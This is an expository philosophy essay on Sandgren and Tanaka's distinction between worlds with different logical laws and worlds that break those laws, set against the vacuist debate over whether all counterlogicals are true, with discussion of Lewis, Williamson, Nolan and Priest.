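# Sandgren and Tanaka on two kinds of logical impossibility and the truth of counterlogicals

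## Why the standard theory makes every counterlogical true

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were so, B would be so", such as "if Suzy had not thrown the rock, the window would not have broken". The if-part is the antecedent and the then-part is the consequent. Usually the antecedent could have been true. If it could not have been, the conditional is a counterpossible. *Counterpossibles*, Alexander Kocurek's survey of the debate, gives the example "if water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist". A counterlogical is a counterpossible whose antecedent is logically impossible. Logicians need counterlogicals to say what would follow if a rival logic they think is wrong were right.

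Intuitionistic logic and LP, the Logic of Paradox, are two rivals to classical logic, the logic of ordinary textbooks. Intuitionistic logic rejects excluded middle, the law that "A or not A" is true for every sentence A, but keeps explosion, the rule that every proposition follows from a contradiction. LP keeps excluded middle and rejects explosion. In LP a sentence can be both true and false, so a contradiction can be true while many other sentences are only false. Anyone who knows these facts will want to accept "if LP were correct, explosion would fail" and deny "if intuitionistic logic were correct, explosion would fail", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) lists as a false counterlogical. If classical logic is correct, the standard theory of counterfactuals makes both of them true. In "Two Kinds of Logical Impossibility" (2020), Alexander Sandgren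 and Koji Tanaka try to explain such differences by separating worlds with different logical laws from worlds where the laws are broken. Their proposal departs from the standard theory, which has serious arguments in its favor.

### The Stalnaker-Lewis truth condition

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) explained counterfactuals by means of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Take a dry match that nobody ever strikes. "If someone had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, even though in some possible worlds someone strikes it in a room without oxygen and nothing happens. Those worlds don't matter, on this theory, because they differ from the actual world more than they need to. Only the closest worlds where the antecedent is true count, and Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's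 *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives Lewis's version in full. Put in terms of possible worlds, "if A were so, C would be so" is true exactly when one of these holds:

- there is no possible world where A is true; or
- some possible world where A and C are both true is closer than any possible world where A is true and C is false.

The first clause covers every counterpossible. It fits the idea behind the second clause, though it can look like a stipulation to tidy up an odd case. A counterfactual is false when there is a close world where the antecedent is true and the consequent isn't. An impossible antecedent is true at no possible world, so no possible world can be a counterexample. Kocurek points out that "All the zebras in my office are wearing pants" is true for the same reason if the office has no zebras in it. Lewis imagined someone shrugging and saying "If that were so, anything you like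 would be true!" in response to an impossible supposition.

Vacuists agree with Lewis that every counterpossible is true simply because its antecedent is impossible. Non-vacuists hold that some counterpossibles are false.

Their best-known example involves Thomas Hobbes, who tried repeatedly to square the circle, a construction that mathematicians later proved impossible. Daniel Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, asked what would have happened if Hobbes had succeeded. Sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and that conditional looks true. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, everything would have been the case" looks false. Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, sharpens the contrast by giving the two conditionals opposite consequents:

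- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, the sick children would have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, the sick children would not have cared.

The children could not have known about a secret proof on another continent, and they had more serious things to worry about, so it is natural to judge the first false and the second true. The vacuist also accepts the second, so the dispute is only about the first. Williamson, a vacuist, grants that the temptation to deny the first is strong and counts it as evidence against vacuism, but holds that a good enough theory could outweigh that evidence. Williamson eventually attributes the temptation to a fallible rule of thumb.

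### Two arguments for vacuism

Williamson's shortest argument covers every kind of counterpossible. It uses strict implication. A strictly implies B when there is no possible world where A is true and B is false.

1. If A strictly implies B, then if A were so, B would be so.
2. If A is impossible, then no possible world has A true, and so none has A true and B false. A therefore strictly implies B, whatever B is.
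3. So if A is impossible, then if A were so, B would be so, whatever B is.

Step 2 is elementary modal logic, so whether the argument succeeds depends on step 1. That principle is attractive because if A could not be true without B, it is hard to see how B could be false if A were true. For example, purple cats are necessarily coloured, so if cats were purple, they would be coloured.

Non-vacuists answer that the principle only looks good because people test it on possible antecedents. With an impossible antecedent, the inference sounds terrible: necessarily, Hobbes did not square the circle, so if he had, he would have ended world hunger. Kocurek is not sure why it sounds terrible. If the premise is instead "necessarily, if Hobbes squared the circle, he ended world hunger", the step to the counterfactual sounds less bad to Kocurek. Perhaps people accept step 1 and reject step 2, the claim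 that an impossibility necessitates everything. Intuition about this inference does not settle the matter for either side.

Williamson also argues that vacuism doesn't depend on the details of Lewis's or Stalnaker's theory. Suppose that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on the set of possible worlds where its antecedent is true and the set of those worlds where its consequent is also true. If the antecedent is impossible, both sets are empty, whatever the consequent, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. They can't all be false, because "if A were so, A would be so" ought to be true for every A, so they are all true. Anyone who thinks some counterpossibles are false must either let the truth of a counterfactual depend on something besides possible worlds or deny that "if A were so, A would be so" is always true.

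Lewis's separate argument concerns only logically impossible antecedents. Lewis thought a counterfactual ought to be true whenever its antecedent logically implies its consequent, and a contradictory antecedent implies anything. The argument rests on two premises that look even safer than Williamson's step 1. *Identity* is the triviality just mentioned, that if A were so, A would be so. *Closure* is the principle that when B would be so if A were so, and B logically implies C, then C would also be so if A were so. Rohan French (2024), in *Reflection*, illustrates the derivation with an example in which X is the sentence "2 + 2 = 4 and it is not the case that 2 + 2 = 4".

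1. If X were so, X would be so (by Identity).
2. "We would not be surprised" follows from X by logic (by explosion, since X is a contradiction).
3. So if X were so, we would not be surprised (by Closure).

Any other sentence could replace "we would not be surprised", so every counterfactual with X as its antecedent is true. Closure is hard to give up because people need it to reason inside a supposition, working out one consequence and then drawing others from it.

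Lewis's argument applies directly to explicit contradictions like X. "Intuitionistic logic is correct" is not an explicit contradiction, and a classical logician can't derive an arbitrary sentence from its form alone. Lewis's argument covers conditionals about rival logics only if we add that the correctness of classical logic is itself a truth of logic, so that the antecedent contradicts a logical truth. Williamson's argument doesn't need this addition, because it requires only that the antecedent be impossible.

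A moderate can also accept Lewis's argument and reject Williamson's. Consider "if water were hydrogen peroxide, life would flourish". The antecedent is impossible, on the usual view that water is H₂O by its nature, but chemists found that out by experiment, and logic alone doesn't let us deduce every conclusion from "water is hydrogen peroxide". Lewis's argument therefore doesn't apply to this conditional, and the moderate can call it false. But the moderate can't extend Closure to cover everything that B necessitates, as well as everything that follows from B by logic. Kocurek notes that Identity and the extended principle together yield Williamson's step 1, and with it vacuism about every impossible antecedent.

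Kocurek cites Jeffrey Goodman and Boris Kment as philosophers who treat counterlogicals as vacuously true while allowing other counterpossibles to be false. This moderate position is attractive partly because it protects the logic of counterfactuals from cases like the following. Suppose that if every instance of conjunction elimination (the rule that takes "P and Q" to "P") had failed, Priya and Quinn would both have been sad. Inferring that Priya would have been sad uses the rule that fails in the imagined case. Similar cases threaten nearly every principle for reasoning with counterfactuals, and the moderate avoids the problem by making all counterlogicals true. But the moderate must then count both conditionals about the failure of explosion, under LP and under intuitionistic logic, as true, and the apparent difference between them still needs an explanation.

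### Impossible worlds and their price

Full non-vacuists usually keep the idea of closeness but add impossible worlds, points at which something impossible is true. They count a counterfactual as true when its consequent is true at all the closest worlds, possible or impossible, where its antecedent is true. Nolan holds that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. One impossible world is the "explosion" world, where every proposition is true. It is about as unlike the actual world as anything could be, so it is much farther away than a world where Hobbes secretly squares the circle and little else changes. In the closer world, the sick children don't care, so "they would have cared" is false.

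Accepting impossible worlds is less extravagant than it sounds. Lewis rejected them because he took other worlds to be as real and concrete as this one, so a world with a round square would contain a real, concrete round square. Most philosophers think of worlds as abstract representations, such as sets of sentences, and a set of sentences can include a contradiction. A classical logician can also accept impossible worlds without changing logics, because an argument is still valid when it preserves truth at every *possible* world. Nolan uses impossible worlds only to evaluate counterfactual conditionals.

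Allowing impossible worlds means giving up step 1 of Williamson's argument. B can be true at every possible world where A is true but false at the closest impossible world where A is true, so strict implication no longer guarantees the counterfactual. Closure also fails, even when restricted to logical consequence. Nolan imagines an electron in a distant galaxy that both has and lacks negative charge. By classical logic, it follows that Nolan is a tap-dancing squid. But at the nearest world with such an electron, the contradiction is confined to the distant galaxy and Nolan is still a philosopher. So it is true that if there were such an electron, there would be such an electron, but false that if there were such an electron, Nolan would be a squid.

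Most everyday counterfactuals have possible antecedents, and a theory that made ordinary reasoning about them invalid would be hard to accept. The usual solution is a condition that Nolan called the Strangeness of Impossibility, which says that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is. Only possible worlds then matter to the truth of a counterfactual with a possible antecedent, so the old rules still apply to it. French shows that if we take any theorem of a simple vacuist logic and replace each "if A were so, B would be so" in it with "if A is possible, then if A were so, B would be so", the result is a theorem of the matching non-vacuist logic. So the non-vacuist can make all the inferences the vacuist makes, provided that the antecedents are possible.

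Nolan proposed the condition but doubted it because of an example about logic. An open-minded classical logician might accept that if experts came to find intuitionistic logic a much better basis for mathematics, and it led to breakthroughs in field after field, then it would turn out to be correct. The antecedent of this conditional is possible, but the classical logician thinks the consequent is impossible. The conditional can therefore be true only if some mildly impossible world is closer than the possible worlds where the experts are all mistaken. Nolan allows that this may really be a conditional about evidence, in which case it is not a counterexample.

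Some non-vacuists have another reply to Lewis's argument. They concede that Closure holds in many conversations but deny that it holds in all of them, because the truth of a counterfactual shifts with context. If Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb if we are discussing his ruthlessness, but catapults if we are discussing the weapons he knew. In a logic class, what matters is what follows from what. The teacher derives a conclusion from some premises and then says that if the premises were true, the conclusion would be true. The closest worlds in that setting are those that obey the correct logic, and if classical logic is correct, the only such world where a contradiction is true is one where everything is true. On this view, Lewis's argument succeeds in the logic class, but it is a mistake to extend its conclusion to every other conversation.

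A calculus lesson is a plausible example of a conversation in which not every counterlogical is true. Old textbooks treated a quantity as greater than zero at one step of a calculation and equal to zero at another. Suppose a teacher asks, "If there were such a quantity, and a car's speed after t seconds were 7t metres per second, what would its acceleration be after five seconds?" The answer is 7 metres per second squared. A student who writes 35 will rightly lose the mark, even if they protest that every answer follows from a contradictory supposition.

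The reply explains why Closure seems beyond question to people trained in logic. It is weaker as a proof that false counterlogicals exist, since a vacuist can say that the student broke the rules of the exercise without saying anything false. Kocurek reports a further worry from Williamson. Mathematicians often argue by reductio in counterfactual form, for example, that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be composite, because it would be larger than p. If the truth of such conditionals depended on their appearing in a proof, they should sound false in some other setting, and it is hard to find one where they do.

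A non-vacuist who can answer that worry still has to say which impossible worlds are closest. Nolan thinks people are often good at judging this. Logicians can say quite exactly which theorems would hold if intuitionistic logic were the one true logic, and nobody supposes that the price of eggs would be very different. But Nolan admits that it is much less clear how much of classical mathematics would still hold at the nearest intuitionistic world.

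## Sandgren and Tanaka's distinction between different laws and broken laws

When Nolan asks about the nearest intuitionistic world, he assumes that such a world is impossible if classical logic is correct. In *Two Kinds of Logical Impossibility*, Sandgren and Tanaka distinguish two reasons it might be impossible. Its logical laws might differ from ours, or something might happen there that breaks our logical laws. They argue that a world can have either feature without the other, and that people rely on both when they judge conditionals about rival logics.

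### Six conditionals about rival logics

A countermetalogical is a counterlogical whose antecedent is about which logic is correct. The paper opens with six of them, all of the form "if logic L were correct, it would be impossible to make this inference validly". Besides the logics already described, they involve Trivial Logic, in which every inference is valid, and Nihilist Logic, in which none is.

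| | Logic supposed correct | Inference said to be impossible to make validly | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Classical logic | From a contradiction to every proposition | False |
| B | LP | From a contradiction to every proposition | True |
| C | LP | From "not not p" to p | False |
| D | Intuitionistic logic | From "not not p" to p | True |
| E | Trivial Logic | From p to p | False |
| F | Nihilist Logic | From p to p | True |

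The two conditionals in each pair have the same consequent, so only the choice of logic can explain why one seems false and the other true.

Sandgren and Tanaka treat these verdicts as data. They never mention vacuism, and they offer no argument that would persuade someone who rejects the verdicts. They care about the conditionals because logicians constantly need to know which inferences would be valid if some logic were correct, including logics they reject. A vacuist who thinks classical logic is necessarily correct would agree with four of the six verdicts. A has a true antecedent and a false consequent, so it is false on any theory, and vacuism makes B, D and F true. The vacuist would disagree about C and E, which vacuism also makes true.

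### How worlds can differ without a violation

For Sandgren and Tanaka, the logical laws of a world are a list of the entailment statements that are true there. An entailment statement has the form p ⊨ q, meaning that q follows validly from p. If nothing is to the left of ⊨, q is a logical truth. The list is only a standard for assessing inferences, and nobody at the world has to reason by it.

Two worlds are logically *different* when they have different lists of laws. A world contains a *violation* of some laws when what is true there conflicts with them. Suppose one world's list includes disjunctive syllogism, the rule that lets us infer "q" from "p" and "not p, or q". If both premises are true at a world but "q" isn't, that world contains a violation of the first world's laws. Sandgren and Tanaka also allow one list of laws to violate another. Their example is a list on which the same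 inference is both valid and invalid, which would violate the laws of classical logic. They admit that nobody has yet shown that a logic could produce such a list.

Two worlds can have different logical laws without either violating the other's laws. Suppose one world has classical laws and no true contradictions, and another has the laws of LP. Their laws differ because explosion is a law of classical logic but not of LP. Every inference that is valid in LP is also valid in classical logic, so if nothing at the classical world breaks a classical law, nothing there breaks an LP law either. Whether the LP world violates classical laws depends on what is true there. If it contains a true contradiction and some sentence that isn't true, it violates explosion. If it contains no true contradictions, it may violate no classical law, even though its laws are different.

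A world that violates the laws of logic without having different laws is harder to picture. The examples come from relevant logics, which reject conditionals whose two parts have nothing to do with each other, such as "if it is raining, then if snow is white, snow is white". To make that conditional fail, logicians use a world where it is raining but "if snow is white, snow is white" isn't true, even though the latter is a logical truth of most relevant logics. Tanaka had already used such worlds in *Logically Impossible Worlds* (2018) to explain what it means for the laws of logic to fail. In a 2022 review of Francesco Berto and Mark Jago's *Impossible Worlds*, Tanaka adds that these worlds have the same laws and break them, rather than following an alternative logic.

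Sandgren and Tanaka put both notions into one model. In it, any set of statements, including statements about entailment, is true at some world and false at some world. One world *accesses* another when nothing in the second violates the first one's laws. A statement is logically possible at a world when that world accesses one where the statement is true. In the example above, the LP world accesses the classical world, but if a contradiction is true at the LP world and some other statement is not, the classical world doesn't access it.

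A world is therefore possible or impossible only relative to some set of laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on impossible worlds credits Sandgren and Tanaka with this relative notion and calls it "relatively new and under-explored". Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, also divide the impossible into kinds, but they hold classical logic fixed as the standard.

Within the model, Sandgren and Tanaka give a second definition of difference, on which two worlds are logically different when one accesses a world that the other doesn't. Worlds with different lists of laws can still count as logically the same under this definition. Suppose one world's list contains p ⊨ q and q ⊨ r, and another's contains those two and p ⊨ r. Any world where p is true and r isn't already breaks one of the two shared laws, so adding p ⊨ r excludes no more worlds. This doesn't affect the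 six conditionals, since the logics in each pair permit different worlds.

### Evaluating a conditional in two steps

To evaluate a countermetalogical, we suppose that a world with the named logic is the actual world and then ask what is impossible by that world's laws. According to Sandgren and Tanaka, A is true exactly when this conditional holds: if the actual laws were classical, the actual world would access no world where explosion is valid. They say the same condition, with the appropriate substitutions, covers the other countermetalogicals.

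They contrast these conditionals with G, "If I was human and not human, pigs would fly." Its antecedent supposes a fact that may break the actual laws of logic, without supposing that those laws are different, so G doesn't require us to suppose that a world with other laws is actual. Sandgren and Tanaka don't say whether G is true, only that its truth value depends partly on what the actual laws are. Many worlds contain someone who is both human and not human, and pigs fly at only some of them. The distinction doesn't determine which of these worlds matter, so an account of G still needs something like Nolan's closeness.

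### Impossible but possibly possible

In *The Many Faces of Impossibility* (2024), Tanaka and Sandgren illustrate a surprising consequence of the model for possibility with an example about physics, suggested by Graham Priest. Suppose that no lump of gold in our world weighs 100 kilograms or more, but only by accident. Suppose also that another world has the same lumps of gold and an extra law of nature, that any lump of 100 kilograms or more explodes. Nothing in our world breaks the extra law, so our world is possible by that world's standards. But a stable lump of 101 kilograms is possible only by our world's standards.

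The 2020 paper constructs the logical version with three worlds and a statement a:

- At w1, "not a" is true, and the laws include "not a" as a logical truth. Nothing at w1 breaks its own laws.
- At w2, the facts are the same as at w1, but the laws don't include "not a".
- At w3, a is true, and nothing there breaks the laws of w2.

w1 accesses w2, because "not a" is still true at w2. w2 accesses w3, because the laws of w2 don't exclude a. But w1 doesn't access w3, because a breaks a law of w1. So at w1, a is impossible, yet it is possible that a is possible. Standard systems of modal logic called S4 and S5 don't allow this, since in both of them whatever is possibly possible is possible.

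Philosophers had already doubted that principle for other reasons. Hugh Chandler and Nathan Salmon argued that an ordinary object could have had a slightly different origin but not a very different one, so a very different origin might be possibly possible without being possible. Barbero, Iacona and Voltolini describe this argument in their introduction to the journal issue that reprinted Priest's paper on the subject. Sandgren and Tanaka's case concerns logical possibility, where most people would have expected the principle to be least open to doubt.

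Sandgren and Tanaka are arguing against Priest's *Thinking the Impossible* (2016). Priest also admits worlds where rival logics are correct, and uses them to make some conditionals about intuitionistic logic true and others false. But he holds that there is one class of logically possible worlds, all of which access each other and no other worlds. If intuitionistic logic isn't correct, the worlds where it holds may be outside this class, and so not logically possible in what Priest calls the "veridical sense".

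Against this, Sandgren and Tanaka offer conditional H: if the laws of w1 were correct, a would be logically possible. H should be false, since those laws exclude a. But Priest requires all possible worlds to access the same worlds. If w1 is actual, this requirement means that w1 must access w3, because w1 accesses w2 and w2 accesses w3. That makes a possible at w1, so H is true.

Priest can resist the argument by rejecting its assumption that each world's own laws determine which worlds it accesses. He could say that if w1 were actual, its laws would determine what is possible at every world. Then w2 would not access w3, whatever laws w2 had, and H would be false. Sandgren and Tanaka suggest a sympathetic reading on which Priest's claim is about the actual laws of logic, not all possible sets of laws. The remaining dispute is whether S5 is part of the notion of logical possibility or depends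 on which logical laws hold.

Many philosophers will object that this makes logic too contingent, since if anything is necessary, the laws of logic are. Sandgren and Tanaka reply with the notion of *obstinate* laws. A world's laws are obstinate when every world it can access has access to exactly the same worlds as it does. Relative to obstinate laws, every logical difference is a violation. If the actual laws are obstinate, they couldn't have been different, and the usual inferences of S4 and S5 hold at the actual world.

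Sandgren and Tanaka don't say whether the actual laws are obstinate. They accept that even if the laws are necessary, "there is a kind of contingency about their necessity." That is enough for someone who wants to say that our logical laws could not have been otherwise, but not for someone who thinks logical laws must be necessary whatever they turn out to be.

### A problem with the truth condition

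Sandgren and Tanaka's condition gives the right answer for H, but they don't apply it to B. The test that follows is not theirs, and its result is awkward for them.

1. Suppose that a world with the laws of LP is actual.
2. A classical world without true contradictions breaks no LP law, as the paper itself points out, so the LP world accesses it.
3. At that classical world, every proposition follows validly from a contradiction.
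4. So there is an accessible world in which we could validly infer every proposition from a contradiction, and B is false.

D fails in the same way. Every inference that is valid in intuitionistic logic is also valid in classical logic, so a world that obeys classical logic breaks no intuitionistic law. The intuitionistic world therefore accesses that world, where the inference from "not not p" to p is valid. F also fails, because Nihilist Logic has no laws to break, so its world accesses every world, including those where p follows from p. A, C and E are still false, because a world that breaks none of its own laws accesses itself, so the condition makes all six conditionals false.

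Each accessible world has its own laws, which is a problem when the consequent is about which inferences are valid. It isn't a problem for H, which is about whether a could be true.

The simplest repair is to always judge validity by the laws of the supposed world. Explosion is valid by the laws of the classical world but not by those of LP, so the classical world is no longer a counterexample to B. This repair gives the right verdict on all six conditionals and fits Sandgren and Tanaka's informal description, in which we suppose that a logic is correct and ask what is impossible given that supposition. But it makes accessibility unnecessary, because to evaluate B we only need to see that explosion isn't on the LP list. The six conditionals would then show that we need worlds with different laws, or at least different lists, but not that we need the notion of violation.

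Another option is to let the laws include statements about what doesn't follow. Sandgren and Tanaka allow for this in a note, saying they don't insist that every law has the form p ⊨ q. If the laws of LP include the statement that explosion is invalid, a classical world violates them and the LP world doesn't access it. B is then true, and similar additions rescue D and F. But the classical world was the paper's main example of a world whose laws differ from LP's without violating them, and it would no longer be one. If every list of laws classified each inference as valid or invalid, any two different lists would conflict, and all logical laws would be obstinate. The three-world model would also fail, because the laws of w2 would have to include the statement that "not a" isn't a logical truth. Sandgren and Tanaka could add only some of these negative laws, but they would need a reason to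 include the invalidity of explosion in LP and leave out the corresponding statement at w2.

We can't simply assume that LP's laws are obstinate, because a world's laws already determine which worlds it accesses. If LP's laws were obstinate, an LP world would access only worlds that permit the same things it does, which would exclude the classical world and make B true. But if LP's laws are only a list of valid inferences, the LP world does access the classical world, so its laws aren't obstinate. The empty list of Nihilist Logic can't be obstinate either, since its world accesses every world and most of those worlds access fewer. Obstinacy helps only if we add the negative laws first.

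### What the 2024 book changes

Tanaka and Sandgren give a different truth condition in the book, without discussing the old one's result for B. We still suppose that the named logic is correct, but we then check the worlds *most similar* to the actual world under that supposition, instead of every accessible world. If we suppose that LP is correct, these are LP worlds. Explosion isn't valid at any of them, so B is true. This condition also makes D and F true, and A, C and E false.

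This solves the problem for claims about validity, but it can't be a general account of what "impossible" means in a consequent. Even if there are no purple cows at the worlds most similar to ours, it doesn't follow that purple cows would be impossible if LP were correct. For consequents about facts, like the one in H, we still need to consider all the accessible worlds. The new condition also has the same drawback as the simplest repair to the old one. The most similar worlds have the logic we supposed, so the answer again depends only on what is on that logic's list.

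Tanaka and Sandgren still maintain that countermetalogicals involve both kinds of impossibility. They argue that if explosion were invalid at the most similar classical worlds, those worlds would go against the actual laws. That doesn't fit their own definition of a violation, which requires an inference with true premises and an untrue conclusion. A world can lack explosion as a law without containing such an inference.

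Tanaka and Sandgren define laws more carefully in the book. A law is now an *entailment schema*, a general pattern such as "A and B, therefore A", and an entailment statement is one instance of the pattern. Two worlds are logically different when different schemas hold at them, and a world violates a law when the schema has a counterexample there. They can then ask whether a world's laws match their instances. For example, the rule for forming conjunctions might be a law at a world where it is raining and the grass is wet, but "it is raining and the grass is wet" isn't true. They call the principle that excludes such worlds Logical Humean Supervenience, after Lewis's view that the laws of nature depend on particular facts. They argue that anyone who wants impossible worlds to capture fine distinctions, such as those between necessarily equivalent beliefs, should reject this principle.

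Sandgren and Tanaka also discuss what they call *openness*, a third feature that philosophers have associated with impossible worlds. An open world isn't closed under logical consequence, so something can follow from the truths there without being true. Many non-vacuist theories use open worlds, where "p" can be true and "p or q" untrue. Sandgren and Tanaka doubt that openness is what makes a world impossible. A world where everything is true is closed under every logic, yet most philosophers think it is as impossible as a world can be. An open world also doesn't have to break any logical laws, because it may have none.

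The distinction between different laws and broken laws is more important in the book's discussion of mathematics. Some North American cicadas have a life cycle of 13 years, and some philosophers explain this partly by the fact that 13 is prime. To test the explanation, they ask what would have happened if 13 had had the factors 2 and 6. Tanaka and Sandgren point out that we can imagine this in two ways. We can change the rules of multiplication, or we can keep the rules and suppose that 2 times 6 breaks them by equaling 13. They prefer the second approach for controlling contradictions, because changing the rules would have consequences throughout arithmetic, whereas we can limit the effects of a breach. However, we have to decide for ourselves how far those effects extend, because the rules no longer determine this.

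In the book, unlike in the paper, Tanaka and Sandgren argue against vacuism directly. Someone who accepts LP thinks that explosion can't be valid, so classical logic couldn't be correct. For them, A is a counterpossible. But every proposition follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so A isn't true. Tanaka and Sandgren add that a classical logician can't fault this reasoning, because every step valid in LP is also valid in classical logic. They conclude that even classical logicians should admit that some counterpossibles aren't true.

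The argument doesn't establish that much, because a classical logician can accept every step and still reject the premise that classical logic couldn't be correct. At most, it shows what someone who accepts LP should think about A. Even that person could be a vacuist and say that A is true because its antecedent is impossible. Sandgren and Tanaka call A untrue because explosion is valid in classical logic, but the vacuist doesn't deny that explosion is valid there.

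## Whether the distinction answers the vacuists

The main vacuist papers bear on the distinction but don't reply to it, because they came out before Sandgren and Tanaka's paper. Williamson's appeared in 2017, in the *Argumenta* issue *Thinking the (Im)possible*. Nina Emery and Christopher Hill's comments on Boris Kment's book *Modality and Explanatory Reasoning* came out the same year. In *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* (2021), Kocurek and Jerzak discussed the distinction and used a version of it to defend a position between vacuism and non-vacuism.

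### Which vacuist argument covers rival logics

Williamson discusses one conditional of the kind Sandgren and Tanaka care about: if intuitionistic logic were the correct logic, excluded middle would still be valid without restriction. The non-vacuists Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno call it false. Williamson notices that the antecedent is a claim about logic and doesn't contradict a truth of ordinary logic, but says that "for present purposes the difference does not matter."

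If Sandgren and Tanaka are right, the distinction can matter. Lewis's argument applies only to antecedents that logic refutes, and ordinary logic can't express claims about which logic is correct. Kocurek and Jerzak point out that we can come closer to expressing one by stating excluded middle as "for every proposition p, necessarily, p or not p". The standard logic for such sentences proves this one, so Lewis's argument applies to its negation. But that logic assumes that every possible world obeys classical logic. In Sandgren and Tanaka's model, an intuitionistic world may have no exceptions to excluded middle but still access worlds that have them, so the negation can be true there without contradiction.

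The argument from strict implication applies whenever the antecedent is true at no possible world. Suppose our laws are classical. If nothing at some LP world breaks them, our world accesses that world, and it is logically possible for LP to be correct. By the model's standard, Conditional B (if LP were correct, explosion would be invalid) is then not a counterpossible, and a vacuist could evaluate it like any other counterfactual. But if our laws are obstinate, so that every logical difference counts as a violation, our world accesses no LP world. The antecedent is then impossible, and the argument applies.

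The model gives a reason to doubt that the antecedents of counterlogicals are impossible, but only if our logical laws aren't obstinate. It doesn't show that a conditional with an impossible antecedent can be false.

A vacuist can reply that this is the wrong kind of possibility. Williamson ties counterfactuals to *metaphysical* possibility, the most inclusive kind of objective possibility. There may be a looser, logical sense in which Socrates could have been Plato, but Williamson says it arguably isn't objective. He also argues that whatever is possibly possible in the metaphysical sense is possible in that sense, because being possibly possible is itself a kind of objective possibility and metaphysical possibility includes every such kind. The vacuist can therefore accept Sandgren and Tanaka's relative notion and still insist, as most philosophers would, that the same logical laws hold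 at every metaphysically possible world. Conditional C, which says that the step from "not not p" to p would be invalid if LP were correct, is then true, and the vacuist has to explain why it seems false.

### Williamson's rule of thumb

Williamson thinks that we usually evaluate a counterfactual by supposing the antecedent, judging the consequent under that supposition, and giving the same verdict on the whole conditional. This habit produces the rule of thumb that if we accept one of "if A were so, B would be so" and "if A were so, B would not be so", we should reject the other. He cites psychological evidence that people treat such pairs as inconsistent. In the excluded-middle example, we suppose that intuitionistic logic is correct, remember that it rejects excluded middle, and so reject the claim that excluded middle would still be valid, without ever asking whether intuitionistic logic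 could have been correct.

The rule holds when the antecedent is possible, but Williamson argues that everyone must allow exceptions when it is impossible. In the proof that there is no largest prime, mathematicians accept that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be composite. They also accept that p! + 1 would then be prime, because no prime up to p divides it.

Another of Williamson's examples is "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3". This seems false, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were one too, their difference, 1, would be divisible by 3, and so would 289 + 1, which is 290. Williamson thinks that when a supposition leads to both B and not-B, we accept whichever we reach first, and that we reject this conditional because the reasoning against it is shorter.

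This explanation fits conditionals about rival logics less well. When we suppose that 289 is divisible by 3, we keep the laws of arithmetic and can derive both conclusions from them, but supposing that LP is correct replaces the laws. The step from "not not p" to p is on LP's list of valid inferences, and reasoning further from that list won't show that it's invalid. To derive that, we have to add that classical logic is also the one correct logic, which makes the supposition contradict itself, and then apply explosion. Williamson could insist on adding this, on the ground that necessary truths hold under any supposition, but a non-vacuist has no reason to hold fixed what the antecedent denies. The difference between broken laws and different laws therefore helps the non-vacuist, because Williamson's best evidence that our first impressions are mistaken comes from cases where the laws stay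 the same and something breaks them.

Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, make a similar reply about arithmetic. Suppose someone is asked for 5 + 7 and answers 11. It seems false that the answer would have been right if 5 + 7 were 13. Williamson argued that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1, so anyone with 0 right answers would have 1. Berto and colleagues answer that this reasoning relies on the usual rules for subtraction, and that we need a special reason to keep those rules when supposing that the sums are different, such as being in the middle of a proof.

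Sandgren and Tanaka also describe a conversation where the usual reasoning about primes would be out of place. Some finitists think there is a greatest number. In a discussion of their view, someone could rightly claim that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime. Nobody in that discussion can assume that every number has a successor, and so that p! + 1 exists. This partly answers Williamson's complaint that it's hard to find a setting where the conditionals used in the proof sound wrong.

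Berto and colleagues also argue that the rule of thumb makes the wrong predictions. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and it still seems true if we change the ending to "it would not be raining". But with the endings "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday", both conditionals seem false. The rule is to reject a conditional after accepting its opposite, so it can't explain why we reject both.

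In his paper, Williamson answers the first pair by saying that we can override the rule when we think carefully. Kocurek complains that this makes it hard to say what would count as a counterexample. The more general rule in Williamson's later book *Suppose and Tell* (2020) may help with the second pair. As McLoone, Grützner and Stuart describe it in *Counterpossibles in Science*, the new rule lets us reject a conditional as soon as we reject its consequent under the supposition, without first accepting the opposite conditional. But it isn't clear why we would reject both "it is Tuesday" and "it is not Tuesday" under the same supposition, when the natural attitude is to be unsure.

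In *About the Basis for the Debate of Counterpossibles*, Sendłak (2019) suggests amending the rule so that it applies only when the antecedent doesn't allow us to accept both conditionals. "It is raining and not raining" allows this, so the amended rule gives the right result for the first pair. A non-vacuist can add that "LP is correct" doesn't allow us to say that the step from "not not p" to p would be both valid and invalid. A vacuist will say that every impossible antecedent allows it. Sendłak grants that both sides can accept the amended rule, so the amendment removes an objection to non-vacuism but gives it little support.

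### What biologists said about impossible rabbits

McLoone and colleagues tested whether scientists treat counterpossibles as trivially true. They showed 86 biologists the logistic equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), which describes how a population of size N grows when its habitat can support K individuals. Because the equation treats N as continuous, it implies that there can be fractional numbers of living rabbits. The researchers explained what metaphysical possibility is, asked whether this was possible, and then asked about two conditionals. Of the 76 who judged the first, 51 said it was true that if a population of rabbits satisfied the equation's assumptions, its size would eventually equal K. Of the 68 who judged the second, 54 said it was false that if a population of rabbits satisfied those assumptions, it would eventually go extinct.

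Nobody defended a verdict by saying that the antecedent was impossible. Most of those who explained their verdicts appealed to the mathematics. Some of them called the first conditional false because the population would approach K without reaching it. McLoone and colleagues count this as a misunderstanding, but it is correct for any population that starts below K.

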